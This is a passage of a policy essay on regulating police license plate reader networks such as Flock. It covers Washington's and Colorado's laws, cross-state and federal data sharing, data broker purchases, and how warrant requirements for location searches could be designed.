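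Protests are harder, because a search with a lawful purpose can still produce a list of demonstrators. If someone burns a police car at a march, detectives may search the nearby cameras because arson is a felony, but an area search also returns the plate of everyone who parked there to attend. Washington's ban probably doesn't prevent this, since the detectives are investigating the fire. A legislature could limit such a search to the minutes around the crime and forbid police to keep or reuse plates not linked to it.

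More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of Flock searches in connection with protests, according to an analysis EFF published in November 2025. The analysis covered more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies. Some of the protest-related searches may have concerned real crimes, but the reasons recorded in the logs are often too short to tell.

### Protected places

A law can also keep cameras away from certain places. Washington forbids agencies to collect plate data at facilities that provide protected health care or handle immigration matters, and at schools, places of worship, courts and food banks. The ban is narrower than its references to "immediate surroundings" and "access to or from" the premises suggest, because the act defines "facilities" as only the buildings and immediately adjacent car parks that mainly or exclusively serve them.

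This protection is narrow. If a clinic in a shopping centre shares a car park with a supermarket, the car park is not part of the facility. A camera at the car park's entrance may still be in the clinic's immediate surroundings, but the act doesn't say how far those extend. It is also unclear whether the act covers the surroundings of, and access to, the other places it lists, because the words about surroundings and access come before the reference to health care, while the other places follow a separate "at". A court could therefore decide that the street outside a mosque is unprotected.

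Even a clear rule would leave gaps. If a road leads only to a clinic, a camera half a mile away records the clinic's visitors almost as well as one at the door. A fixed distance, such as 200 metres, would be easier to apply, but in a dense city it could rule out cameras on most streets because schools and churches are so common. Police would also lose readings near schools, where a missing child may last have been seen. A more precise rule would allow the cameras but forbid area searches centred on a protected place unless a judge approves.

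### How sharing defeats a local rule

Even when an agency follows its own state's purpose limits, police elsewhere can search its cameras for purposes the state forbids. In 2025, an agency could use Flock's national search tool to search other participating agencies' cameras only if it opened its own cameras to them, which gave small police forces a strong reason to share everything.

On May 9, 2025, a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman using more than 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. The deputy gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female", according to 404 Media, which reported the search. The sheriff said the woman's family feared for her safety. Records published later that year showed deputies had opened an investigation into the death of the fetus and asked prosecutors about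 charging her.

Illinois law already required out-of-state police to promise in writing not to use Illinois plate data for immigration or abortion cases. After the Texas search, the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, audited the data of Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb, and found 262 immigration-related searches by outside agencies between January and April 2025. In August, a wider audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data in breach of state law. Flock acknowledged limited pilot programmes with federal agencies and paused them.

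Federal agents can also get results without their own accounts. 404 Media reported in May 2025 that search logs from Danville, Illinois, contained more than 4,000 searches that state and local police across the country had apparently run for federal agencies or for immigration purposes. In another Illinois case, a federal drug agent used a local detective's password.

In October 2025, the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights reported that at least eight police agencies in the state had opened their networks directly to the Border Patrol that year. The Border Patrol also appeared to have accessed data from at least ten others that had not explicitly agreed. The same month, California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon for sharing plate data with police in more than two dozen states. A 2015 statute lets California agencies share this data only with another "public agency".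 The dispute is over whether that term covers police in other states, a question the legislature could have settled by adding the words "of this state".

In February 2026, police in Mountain View, California, turned off their cameras after finding that federal agencies had been able to search data from one of them in 2024, through a setting the department said it had never approved. In October, Schwartz and Alajaji wrote that EFF had recently documented police using camera networks to search for immigrants.

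Promises and policies fail partly because there are so many searches. The small Virginia town with nearly seven million outside accesses in a year averaged about 19,000 a day. If one search in a thousand broke Virginia's rules, there would be about 19 unlawful searches a day among thousands of vague entries by people the town's police had never met.

### Ways to limit sharing

The simplest remedy is to give outsiders no access. Washington's act lets an agency give direct access to its system only to other state or local agencies that the act authorises to collect plate data. This appears to exclude federal agencies and police from other states. But the preceding clause forbids an agency to "disclose, share, or permit access" to the data except as required in a judicial proceeding. Read alone, that clause would stop Seattle's police from sharing plate readings even with Tacoma's. A court would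 probably treat access by other Washington agencies as an exception, but the legislature should have stated that exception in the act.

The ACLU's bill requires out-of-state users to get a probable cause warrant or another valid court order. It doesn't specify which state's courts must issue the order, so a Texas judge's order in an abortion case might be enough. A bill that relied on court orders would need to require one from a court in the state that holds the data, for conduct that is also a crime there.

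Under the same bill, an agency may give data to another agency in its own state without a warrant only if the recipient agrees not to pass them on, unless another law requires it. The bill also forbids any other entity from accessing the data directly, so an outside detective has to ask for particular data. This is slower than searching a shared network, but it means somebody has to read each request.

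Default settings matter because few police chiefs look closely at a vendor's settings. Washington requires vendors to set their systems to share nothing with unauthorised agencies, and bars updates that change an agency's sharing permissions without its "knowledge or explicit consent", so a notice might be enough. Contracts can also restrict sharing. Braga (2026), in *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*, reports that in Connecticut, Flock cannot share plate data for immigration enforcement.

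These technical barriers do not stop an officer with a valid account from running a search as a favour and reading the result over the phone. Washington's act forbids this if the purpose is immigration enforcement, and makes it a crime if the officer acts wilfully. A statute could make such favours visible by requiring the officer to record who asked for the search, and by treating it as a search by the requester's agency.

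### When criminals cross borders

Police object that these limits help anyone who can cross a state line. A driver leaving Spokane can reach Idaho in about half an hour, and drug traffickers and car thieves often work across several states. The objection is sound where police need to find a car quickly, and neither Washington's act nor the ACLU's bill deals with it well.

If a man abducts a child in Spokane and drives east, Spokane's police can send Idaho's police a plate number they got from a witness, because it didn't come from a camera. Idaho's police can then add the number to their hot list and stop the car when a camera reads its plate. This protects the child without giving Idaho any readings of other people's cars. But if a Spokane camera photographed the car on the road to the border, telling Idaho where and when would literally be disclosing plate-reader data. Washington's act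 has no emergency exception for that, and the ACLU's bill would require a court order before Idaho's police could use the reading.

A better design would let police exchange hot lists freely for serious crimes and answer requests about a single vehicle. The requesting officer would give the plate, the dates, the offence and a case number. Police in the state that holds the data would check that their own law allows the search, then send only that vehicle's sightings. If someone's life were in danger, they could answer at once and record the reason afterwards.

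| Rule | A kidnapper drives into the next state | Police elsewhere look for an abortion patient | A local officer searches as a favour to an immigration agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | Police there cannot get the sightings | Stops the search | Does not stop it |
| Court order for outsiders | Delay while a judge considers it | Stops it, if the order must come from a court in the state holding the data | Does not stop it |
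| Ban on passing data on | Little help or harm | Does not stop police who already have direct access | Makes it unlawful, but hard to detect |
| Sharing off by default | Works if the agencies have switched sharing on | Stops it until an agency switches sharing on | Does not stop it |
| Single-vehicle requests, with an emergency exception | Police get the sightings within minutes | Stops it if someone checks the stated reason | Makes it visible if the officer must record who asked |

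Under the single-vehicle rule, a detective with no plate number cannot search three states for a grey pickup truck, and may not know which agencies to ask. A legislature could allow such searches across state lines with a court order. Police would still lose some leads in fast-moving cases, but the law would avoid opening every driver's location history to thousands of agencies. The number of leads lost is unknown because agencies seldom record whether the decisive reading came from another state.

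### How far a state can bind federal agencies

A state has considerable power over its data until a federal agency gets a copy. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the federal government cannot order state and local officers to carry out a federal programme. A legislature may therefore forbid its police to run searches for immigration agents. Federal law bars states from forbidding their officials to share information about a person's immigration status, but a federal appeals court read that rule narrowly in 2019, and a record of a car's location is not immigration status.

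A state cannot block a federal warrant or a valid subpoena that a federal court enforces, and Washington's law allows for this with an exception for disclosures required in a judicial proceeding. An immigration agency can issue some subpoenas without a judge, but Washington's wording lets a police department refuse them until the agency goes to court. By then the department may have deleted the readings.

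Once a federal agency holds the data, the state can do little. Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and a state generally may not regulate how the federal government operates. Washington's 21-day limit, for example, would not require the Border Patrol to delete its copy. A state prosecutor who charged a federal agent with misusing the data would face a strong claim of immunity if the agent had acted within federal authority. The state can still punish the local officer who handed over the data and the vendor who opened the network, so its rules have to take effect before the transfer.

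*EFF's Policy Position on ALPR Surveillance* (Hamid, Schwartz and Tsukayama, 2026) argues for eliminating plate readers, partly because police, immigration agents and vendors can all search the stored readings. This argument is strongest against networks that keep every reading for months, and weaker against a system that immediately deletes readings that don't match a watchlist, because that would leave a federal agency almost nothing to take.

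### Buying data instead of collecting them

An agency barred from collecting or searching a record can sometimes buy it. Data brokers sell phone locations, address histories and, in some cases, license plate readings from privately owned cameras. In 2018 ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, gained access to Vigilant's national plate database through a contract with a Thomson Reuters company. EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), a letter to Senate committees, objects to a new multi-year agreement that gives ICE and its parent department access to CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters platform that combines personal information on millions of people.

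The government argues that buying data on the open market is not a search, because no one is compelled to hand it over. Critics reply that if police need a warrant to demand phone locations under *Carpenter*, they should not be able to avoid the warrant by buying the data. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often they do this. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute at New York University's law school, a working group commissioned by the Director of National Intelligence warned that even the intelligence agencies did not know precisely what they had bought. The director's office published its first report on such purchases in September 2026. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) criticizes federal police for not making a similar disclosure.

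The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would forbid much of this buying. Its 2026 version is part of a larger surveillance bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 7901* (2026). Federal police could not pay a company, including through access or subscription fees, for data reasonably linkable to a person in the United States, even if names had been removed. They could still obtain the data with a warrant or another legal demand. Courts could not admit evidence from a forbidden purchase if federal police offered it.

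The bill would let federal police buy information that people have voluntarily made public, but not location or biometric information. A broker could therefore not sell federal police license plate readings from cameras on the ground that anyone could see the car. Federal police also could not take data from a state or local agency that had bought the data in a way forbidden to federal police, even if they had not asked the agency to buy it.

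The bill's effect on a city's own Flock cameras is less clear. The city pays Flock a fee and receives readings through Flock's service, so one could argue that it has bought data from a company and that federal police may not take the readings. Flock or the government could answer that the readings are the city's own records. Washington's act supports that answer, because it makes agencies the legal owners of the data their systems collect. If that answer is right, the bill would leave federal access to local cameras mostly unchanged.

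For state and local police, the bill requires only an annual public report of what they spent, what kinds of data they bought and roughly how many people the data covered. It leaves any ban on their purchases to the states. In 2025, Montana became the first state to pass its own version of the bill, according to *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (2026), a presentation from the CPPA, California's privacy regulator. Washington's act forbids agencies to buy plate-reader data. Both that act and the ACLU's bill require a warrant for privately held readings.

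A state can also regulate the companies that sell data. A 2026 bill in the Oregon Legislature, as introduced, would require a court order before data brokers could supply data for enforcing civil law. The bill would affect immigration agencies without singling them out, which should help the state defend it against a claim of discrimination against the federal government. A court could still find that it obstructed federal law. The bill is also broad enough to affect agencies that collect unpaid taxes or child support.

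An earlier version of the federal act passed the House by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024 but stalled in the Senate. In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee adopted a narrower rule that would stop the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals and the firearms agency ATF from using public money to buy personal data, according to Rep. Adriano Espaillat's *Espaillat, Lofgren, and Wyden Lead Congressional Efforts to Close Data Broker Loophole* (2026). In June, ATF cancelled a contract for phone-location data after congressional staff raised legal and privacy concerns. Sen. Ron Wyden (2026) welcomed the decision but said that privacy should not depend on such ad hoc interventions.

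The act's prospects are tied to Section 702, a power to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that reformers want any renewal to close the data broker loophole. Section 702 expired in June 2026 because lawmakers could not agree on terms, although the programme can run for some months longer. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Section 702's supporters hoped to renew it through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, more likely to demand reforms, took its seats. *EFF to Congress* (Guariglia, 2026) objected to that plan on November 20. If the plan succeeds, reformers will lose their best opportunity to attach the act to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass.

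### Using highway money to limit plate readers

Congress can attach conditions to federal money, though it cannot order a city's police to switch off their plate readers as part of a federal programme. In May 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Scott Perry and the Democrat Jesús García, proposed such a condition for a $580 billion highway bill. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's one-sentence *Amendment Offered by Mr. Perry of Pennsylvania* (2026) would bar anyone receiving money under the federal highway title from using plate readers "for any purpose other than tolling". That title funds roads that make up about a quarter of the country's public road mileage, according to WIRED's *A Bipartisan Amendment Would End Police License Plate Tracking Nationwide*.

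The committee rejected the amendment 44 to 18. Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250* records that Perry cited 16 cases of misuse and that another Republican, Mike Ezell, replied that plate readers help police recover abducted children. Many members called the technology a problem but voted against the amendment. The committee then approved the bill 62 to 2, with Perry opposed. Congress was apparently still working on the bill in mid-November, judging by Scripps News' *Congress considers new $130 annual fee for electric vehicles* (2026), which describes a fee like the one in the bill.

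The wording made the amendment easy to oppose. The amendment would have stopped both a hot-list check for a kidnapper's car and a search of a month of stored readings, and it had no exception for emergencies. It also left open whether a city's police count as a "recipient" when the money goes to the state's transport department. The Supreme Court requires funding conditions to be clear, related to the purpose of the money and not so severe that states have no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), it upheld a rule that withheld about 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, a much milder condition than one on every dollar.

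A later proposal, the Flock-Off Act, has a similar weakness. Representative Thomas Massie introduced it in September 2026 to withdraw all federal funds from municipalities that contract with operators of surveillance cameras. *Could Congress's Anti-Flock Surveillance Bill Ban Automated Traffic Enforcement, Too?* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that some road-safety advocates fear the bill's reference to "recording of a motor vehicle" would also end speed and red-light cameras. Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, said he supported those cameras, and Congress could easily copy Washington's exemption for them.

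A narrower condition could apply only to federal grants that pay for plate readers, and require recipients to quickly delete scans that produce no match and refuse outside searches without a court order. It would keep the alerts that Ezell defended. But Congress can also use funding for the opposite purpose. On the same night, Perry proposed cutting off transit money for places that refuse to cooperate with immigration authorities, and that amendment came much closer to passing, losing 35 to 29.

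## Requiring a warrant to search location history

Under Washington's purpose limits, the officer who wants to search for a car also decides whether the law allows it. A warrant rule gives that decision to a judge, who has no stake in the case and hears the reasons before the search. Warrants take up police and court time, and requiring them blocks some searches that would have solved a crime but that officers could not yet justify. Whether the protection outweighs these drawbacks depends on the kind of search.

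### Four kinds of search

Hot-list alerts need the least control because they reveal only where a listed car is at that moment. Requiring a warrant would add little protection if the owner has reported the car stolen or a court has already ordered the driver's arrest. If officers add a plate to the list themselves, a law could require reasonable suspicion, a written reason and an expiry date.

Alerts can add up to a location history. Norfolk's cameras photographed Lee Schmidt's car about 3.5 times a day, so an officer who kept it on a hot list for four weeks would get about 98 alerts without searching a stored record. That is close to the 28 days of GPS tracking in *Jones*. A warrant rule should cover alerts that police use to follow a car over time, perhaps by applying to any listing that lasts more than three days and isn't based on a theft report, an arrest warrant or a missing person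 case.

Searching one camera's records for a short period is also fairly harmless. A detective who checks the camera outside a burgled shop for the ten minutes around the break-in is using it as police have long used the shop's own video. Norfolk's 41 million readings in four weeks average about 350 per camera per hour, so a ten-minute search would return about 60 vehicles, each at a single place. A written note connecting the camera with the crime is probably enough, except where the camera overlooks somewhere like a clinic or a political meeting.

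Review by a judge is most useful when police want to search the history of one vehicle or person. These searches reveal routines and relationships, and police can name their target in the application. If the courts extend *Chatrie* to cameras, the Constitution will require a warrant for these searches even without a statute.

An area search intrudes only slightly on each driver, but it covers hundreds of people whom nobody suspects. A judge has no evidence against them to assess, but can limit the places and time period searched and what police may learn about the people on the resulting list.

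### What should trigger the requirement

The simplest rule is to require a warrant for every search of stored data. Software can enforce it by refusing to run a search without a warrant number, and officers do not have to work out which rule applies. But it sets the same requirement for a search covering ten minutes outside a shop as for one covering a month of someone's movements.

Colorado's bill based the warrant requirement on the age of the record. This makes some practical sense, because the most urgent searches usually concern the most recent readings. But a record's age has little bearing on how much a search reveals. Under the 72-hour version, police could have listed every car parked near yesterday's protest without outside approval. The Supreme Court rejected a similar exemption for short periods of phone data in *Chatrie*, partly because police choose which hours to search.

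A third trigger is aggregation, which would require police to get a warrant for a search that joins sightings from several places. This trigger fits the harm best and still lets police check a single camera without a warrant. It is also the easiest to evade by splitting one search into many. An officer could search each of Norfolk's 175 cameras separately for a certain plate on Tuesday and combine the results in a spreadsheet, and a short script could do this in seconds. An officer could also search for "grey pickup with roof rack" instead of the plate, which a program that counts repeated plate searches would miss.

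| Trigger | What police can do without a judge | How they could get round it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any search of stored data | Receive live alerts | Follow a car by alerts, or claim an emergency | Cover long-running alerts and review every emergency search |
| Records over a certain age | Search anything recent | Repeat the search before the records reach that age | Count all searches for the same vehicle together |
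| Sightings joined from several places | Check one camera at one time | Query the cameras one by one, or export the data and join them elsewhere | Count the sightings returned, and treat bulk exports as searches |

The last fix needs a numerical limit. For example, a statute could require a warrant for any search or series of searches that shows a vehicle at more than two places in 30 days. Any such limit is arbitrary. Judges applying the mosaic theory have struggled to set one because they have to derive it from the Constitution, but a legislature can pick one, as it does for speed limits. The statute should count all of an agency's searches together, or two detectives could avoid the warrant requirement by each searching half of the cameras.

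### How much evidence a judge should require

American law has several standards for how much evidence police need to justify a stop or search. Reasonable suspicion is the lowest, and in a traffic stop the officer applies it without a judge. A statute could have a judge apply it to short searches, such as two days of one car's location readings.

The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute on communications records, sets a standard only slightly higher. Police must give a judge "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Investigators used such an order to get Timothy Carpenter's phone records, and the Supreme Court held that the order was not enough.

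To show probable cause, police need stronger grounds, and those grounds must support a belief that the records contain evidence of a crime, not just that they are relevant. Suppose someone shoots a woman outside her office, and detectives want a month of readings for her business partner's car. They have no reason to suspect him. The readings may well be relevant, since any competent investigation would look at the people she dealt with, so a judge could perhaps grant the weaker order. But the detectives don't have probable cause to believe that the readings contain evidence of the shooting. They might have it if the partner had threatened her by text that morning.

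The strictest model is the federal wiretap law of 1968. It requires probable cause that a particular person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a listed offence. Police must also show that ordinary methods have failed, are unlikely to work or are too dangerous. An order lasts at most 30 days, and officers must avoid recording irrelevant conversations. This procedure suits requests to track someone's face across a city's cameras for weeks, because such tracking, like a wiretap, is continuous and records everyone the target meets. It would be excessive for finding out where a robber's car was last Friday.

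The ACLU bill combines two of these standards in one sentence. A court must issue an order if the applicant offers "specific and articulable facts showing there is probable cause" to believe that the data are relevant and material to an ongoing felony or missing-person case. The opening and closing words follow the communications statute, but "probable cause" replaces its "reasonable grounds". Police therefore need strong grounds, but only for believing that the data are relevant.

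In the shooting example, a judge who focused on "relevant and material" could release the partner's readings, and one who focused on "probable cause" could refuse. The two standards were probably mixed because defendants were given the same procedure as police. A defendant looking for an alibi can't apply for a search warrant, and it would make no sense to require probable cause that the readings show a crime. Stating a separate standard for each would solve this. Police would have to show probable cause that the readings contain evidence of a listed offence, and defendants would have to show that the readings are relevant to the defence.

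The ACLU bill also lets police search the most recent 48 hours without an order in some cases. They may compare captured readings with a hot list, and the bill doesn't require them to make the comparison as the car passes. A hot list can include any vehicle that an agency has determined is relevant and material to an investigation. An officer could apparently add the partner's plate and get two days of sightings, about seven at the Norfolk rate.

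### Washington's rule for privately held readings

Under section 5(4) of the act passed by the Washington State Legislature, an agency needs a "valid, court-issued, probable cause warrant" to obtain privately held plate readings. For readings from its own cameras, it needs only an officer's determination that they are relevant. If a supermarket and the city both have plate readers on the same street, a city detective needs a warrant to see the supermarket's photograph of a car, but can see the city's photograph without anyone else's permission after determining that it is relevant.

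The difference exists because private readings are not subject to the 21-day limit or the list of protected places, so police with free access to them could ignore both. But the rule also applies when nobody is trying to avoid the law, and it has no exception for emergencies or for owners who want to help. The Association of Washington Cities (2026) tells its members that a business or individual cannot volunteer the data. If a garage were robbed and its plate reader recorded the robber's car, the owner would apparently have to wait for the police to get a warrant before sharing the reading.

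Flock Safety's *What does Washington Senate Bill 6002 mean for ALPR use in Washington* describes the requirement more loosely, as "a warrant or court order", and adds that the law does not restrict private owners from deciding whom to share with. It is right about private owners, because section 5(4) restricts what an agency may obtain and not what a shop may offer, but an agency that accepted the offer without a warrant would break the rule. The act's definitions give some support to the phrase "or court order", because they define both "warrant" and "subpoena" as a court order within the meaning of another statute. This would matter if a judge issued a subpoena on a lower standard. But section 5(4) includes the words "probable cause", and a court would probably apply that standard.

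The legislature could have avoided the argument by letting a crime victim hand over readings of that crime and police take any private reading in an emergency if they reported it to a judge afterwards.

### Colorado's attempt

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-070 would have applied its 72-hour warrant rule to the police's own records. The version that the Colorado General Assembly printed after the February amendments stated that a subpoena did not count as a warrant, and it had exceptions for:

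- people who agreed to let officials see their own records, provided this did not expose anyone who had not agreed;
- a registered owner who had reported a vehicle lost or stolen and agreed to the search;
- "exigent circumstances", meaning an emergency that would be over before police could get a warrant; and
- tolls, traffic and parking enforcement, the emergency telephone system and information security.

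Even with a warrant or an exception, officers needed a supervisor's written approval and had to record the facts behind it.

The warrant rule did not work well with the deletion deadline. Agencies had to destroy readings after 30 days, and the exceptions allowing longer storage applied only to information that officials had already accessed lawfully. A detective still gathering evidence for a warrant on day 29 could not have had the readings preserved without anyone viewing them. The ACLU bill's preservation request addresses this case, and any law that combines a warrant rule with a short retention period needs something similar.

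The bill passed its second committee by only 4–3 in April, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Ban Government Access Historical Location Information Database* (2026). On April 29 its sponsors killed it by postponing it to July 4, well after the session ended. Senator Judy Amabile blamed intense police lobbying and a veto threat from Governor Jared Polis, who objected to the warrant provisions, according to the Post Independent's *After pushback from police, Colorado lawmakers kill bill* (2026). Polis's spokesperson said the governor would support writing best practices into law but that the bill "went much further than that".

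Changing the trigger from 24 to 72 hours and the retention period from four to 30 days did not win over the police or the governor, because they disagreed with the sponsors about whether a judge should be involved at all. The sponsors plan to try again next year, and the Institute for Justice (2026), which supported the bill, says it will keep pressing for similar laws.

### The federal bills

The broadest proposal in the U.S. Congress, the *Surveillance Accountability Act* (H.R. 8470), would require a warrant for almost every government search. Representatives Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert introduced it on April 23, 2026. The bill would also bar the government from obtaining personal data from a company without a warrant, even if the company agreed. This would reverse much of the third-party doctrine (Biometric Update, *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric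 searches*).

The bill lists exceptions for things in plain view, identity checks, published information, consent and emergencies. Under a later clause, however, none of these exceptions permits the "warrantless collection, retention, querying, or analysis" of face data or plate readings from public places unless the person concerned has given informed consent. Read literally, this removes the emergency exception for plate readers, so police would need a warrant to search plate readings for a kidnapper's car. The sponsors may not have intended that, and a short amendment would fix it.

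The word "collection" in the bill causes a bigger difficulty. A camera collects a plate number before anyone can know whose it is, so police could never get a warrant for each car in advance. If the bill covers roadside cameras, it effectively bans them, even for hot-list alerts.

It is unclear whether the bill covers them, because its warrant requirement applies only to a "search", defined as an act that intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy, "including" surveillance of a person's travel and the acquisition of location data. The listed acts could count as searches in every case, or only when they intrude on such an expectation. On the second reading, courts would have to decide when they do, and courts are already divided on that question. The Alabama judge whose ruling Sanders describes would presumably find no search, since he held that drivers have no reasonable expectation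 of privacy on public roads.

The bill also doesn't define "the government". It lets people sue those acting under federal authority, which suggests that it would regulate federal agents, but local police own most of the cameras. The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *Surveillance Accountability Act*, still lists it there.

A narrower bill from July would be easier to apply. It would require federal agencies to get a warrant before searching data from state and local surveillance systems, according to Congressman Keith Self's office in *Congressman Keith Self Introduces the PRIVACY Act* (2026). The bill would not restrict city police from searching their own cameras. Six days later, Representative Tim Burchett proposed barring federal agencies from buying, operating or accessing plate readers, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article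 *Your car is being tracked without a warrant* (2026). A ban avoids disputes over what counts as a search, but it would also prevent federal agents from using plate-reader data to find a fugitive, even with a judge's approval.

### Would warrants take too long?

Police object mainly that a warrant requirement would slow investigations. The Colorado Association of Chiefs of Police argued that investigators often start with "breadcrumbs of information", such as part of a plate or a vague description, which are typically too little to establish probable cause. It said that getting a warrant can take days or longer, while leads go cold.

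The first half of this argument is partly mistaken. To search records, police need good reason to think the records contain evidence of a crime, but they don't have to know who committed it. If a witness saw a grey pickup speed away from a shooting, for example, the nearest camera's records very probably include a photograph of it. The argument is stronger when detectives have only a hunch about a particular person. A month of readings might prove them right, but a warrant rule exists to stop searches based on a hunch.

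How long a warrant takes depends on the court. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a case about blood tests for drunk drivers, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that judges in one Kansas county had signed emailed warrants in less than 15 minutes. The applications were simple and standardised, and a complicated one made at three in the morning in a rural county will take longer. A state that wants a warrant rule to work should pay for a judge on call and provide a standard form.

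Delay also matters less for stored records than for a chase, because the records will be the same tomorrow unless someone deletes them. Waiting still does harm when the suspect is about to flee or hurt someone, or when each search produces a clue that leads to the next search.

Flock's position is close to that of the police. In November 2026 its policy director, Andrea Korb, said the company supports independent audits and state laws on its cameras, according to TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026). But she argued that a warrant requirement would burden officers and make the technology much less effective. Flock has a commercial reason to argue this. Experts told Smalley that requiring a warrant for long location histories would make the system significantly less valuable to police.

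Emily Grimmius of the Libertas Institute, which is drafting a warrant bill for Utah, replied that audits find problems only after they have happened. Officers' misuse of the systems is good evidence for her view. The Institute for Justice found at least 14 cases of officers using plate readers to keep watch on partners, former partners or strangers they were attracted to. Prosecutors charged nearly all of these officers and nearly all lost their jobs, so the prospect of punishment had not stopped them. They could search by typing a few words into a box. To get a warrant, they would have had to invent a crime in a sworn statement to a judge, and few would have tried. Fourteen known cases is few compared with millions of searches, though the Institute for Justice thinks the true total is higher.

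### How many warrants?

A rough estimate of the work involved needs four numbers. If an agency runs N searches a year, a share s of them needs a warrant, one warrant covers g searches in the same investigation, and each takes m minutes, then:

warrants a year = N × s ÷ g

hours a year = warrants × m ÷ 60

Agencies publish only the first number, if any. San Diego's officers ran more than 140,000 queries in 2024. The table assumes an hour of police time and ten minutes of a judge's time for each warrant. The 20% share for histories and area searches is a guess. The 10% in the last row is loosely based on Flock's statement that more than 90% of searches without a full plate take place within a week.

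| What needs a warrant | Share of searches | Searches per warrant | Warrants a year | Police hours | Judge hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stored search, separately | 100% | 1 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 23,300 |
| Every stored search, grouped by investigation | 100% | 5 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 4,700 |
| Histories and area searches | 20% | 5 | 5,600 | 5,600 | 930 |
| Records more than a week old | 10% | 5 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 470 |

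At 1,800 working hours a year, the first rule would occupy about 78 officers full time, and in practice police would stop searching. The third would occupy about three officers and half of one judge's time. What triggers the warrant requirement and how searches are grouped therefore affect the workload much more than whether a form takes 45 minutes or an hour.

All these figures are probably too high, because officers would not apply for a warrant for every search they now run. Most of San Diego's queries produced nothing useful, and many would not have been worth an hour of paperwork. Skipping searches would save time, but officers would also skip some useful ones, since nobody knows in advance which will help.

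The number of searches also has to come from the agency that runs them. Counts from the networks searched can be far too high, because a single national search appears in the log of every network it reaches.

Colorado's official estimates suggest that the courts could handle the warrant requests. An early estimate put the bill's cost at $1.8 million, spread over the courts and two other departments, according to Denver7's *Bipartisan bill requiring warrants for license plate reader searches moves forward*. By April the Colorado Legislative Council Staff had lowered the estimate to about $265,000 a year, nearly all for two employees to audit compliance and for software to log searches. They expected the extra work for judges to be "minimal". After another amendment, the analysts treated the audits as optional, and their final note put the cost at zero.

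"Minimal" may be slightly optimistic. If police throughout Colorado searched as often per resident as San Diego police do, the last row of the table would imply about 12,000 warrants a year and 2,000 hours of judges' time, or roughly one full-time judge for the state. The 72-hour trigger would have added more. The official estimates also do not quantify the time local police would spend writing applications, which is the larger part of the work.

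### Emergencies

A workable warrant rule needs an exception for emergencies. The Colorado chiefs thought the one in their state's bill was too narrow. Their example was a stolen vehicle linked to threats of domestic violence, where the danger is growing but may not yet be immediate. The bill had a separate exception for stolen vehicles, so if the car belonged to the victim, she could have agreed to the search at once. If the man making the threats was driving his own car, police would have had to conclude that the threat was urgent enough for the emergency exception.

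A legislature can define emergencies more broadly if a judge reviews each one afterwards. Under the wiretap law, officers may start listening without an order in certain emergencies, but they must apply for one within 48 hours. A statute on location records could let an officer search immediately on a reasonable belief that someone was in danger of death, serious injury or abduction. The officer would have to write down the facts at the time and send them to a judge within two days. If the judge found the search unjustified, police would have to delete the results.

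The duty to report should apply even when the search finds nothing. Otherwise judges would see only the successful searches, and an officer who used the exception to look up a former girlfriend would not have to report it. Colorado's bill required a supervisor's approval and a record of each emergency search, but it did not require anyone to send the record to a judge. Flock's planned system will let officers skip the case code in an emergency and will flag the search for review, which helps auditors but does not involve a court.

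Agencies should also publish the share of their searches that they classify as emergencies. If that share rises from 2% to 40% in the year after a warrant rule takes effect, officers are probably using the emergency exception to avoid the rule.

### Area searches and the missing target

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe "particularly" the place to search and the persons or things to seize. The rule was a response to general warrants, which let officers of the British Crown search wherever they liked. An area search fits this rule badly because police request the list to find out whom to suspect. They may have excellent reason to believe that the robber's car is among 350 readings, but no reason to suspect any of the other drivers.

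In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a warrant to search a bar and its bartender did not allow police to search the customers. According to the Supreme Court's summary of *Chatrie*, the trial judge found that the geofence warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

Staged disclosure, in which police learn more about fewer people at each step, is meant to avoid the problem. The *Chatrie* warrant worked this way, but a magistrate approved the whole plan only once, and police and Google then decided between themselves who would be included in the next stage. A statute could require the officer to return to the judge before each new stage and explain why those people were chosen.

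Plate-reader software could help narrow the results before an officer sees any of them. Suppose three burglaries each happened near a different camera, and police want to search the hour around each one. At Norfolk's average rate, the three cameras would have about 1,050 readings for those hours. If the warrant covered only vehicles that all three cameras recorded, police might receive two plates, one of them a courier's. The warrant would then have a target of sorts, because it would describe the vehicle by its movements, even though nobody yet knew its plate number.

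A single shooting with no description of a car is harder, because police have nothing to compare the readings with. The judge could first let police see the number of readings, then a list of makes, colours and times without plates or photographs, and only then the plates of vehicles that the officer had given a reason to examine. The list must not show where the vehicles went next, because the location studies found that a few points can identify someone even without a name.

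Google had some interest in resisting the police in *Chatrie*, but when a police department runs its own cameras, no outside party is there to resist. The statute would have to give the key that reveals the hidden license plate numbers to someone outside the department, such as a court official. Otherwise, the staged process would depend on officers choosing not to look at the numbers early.

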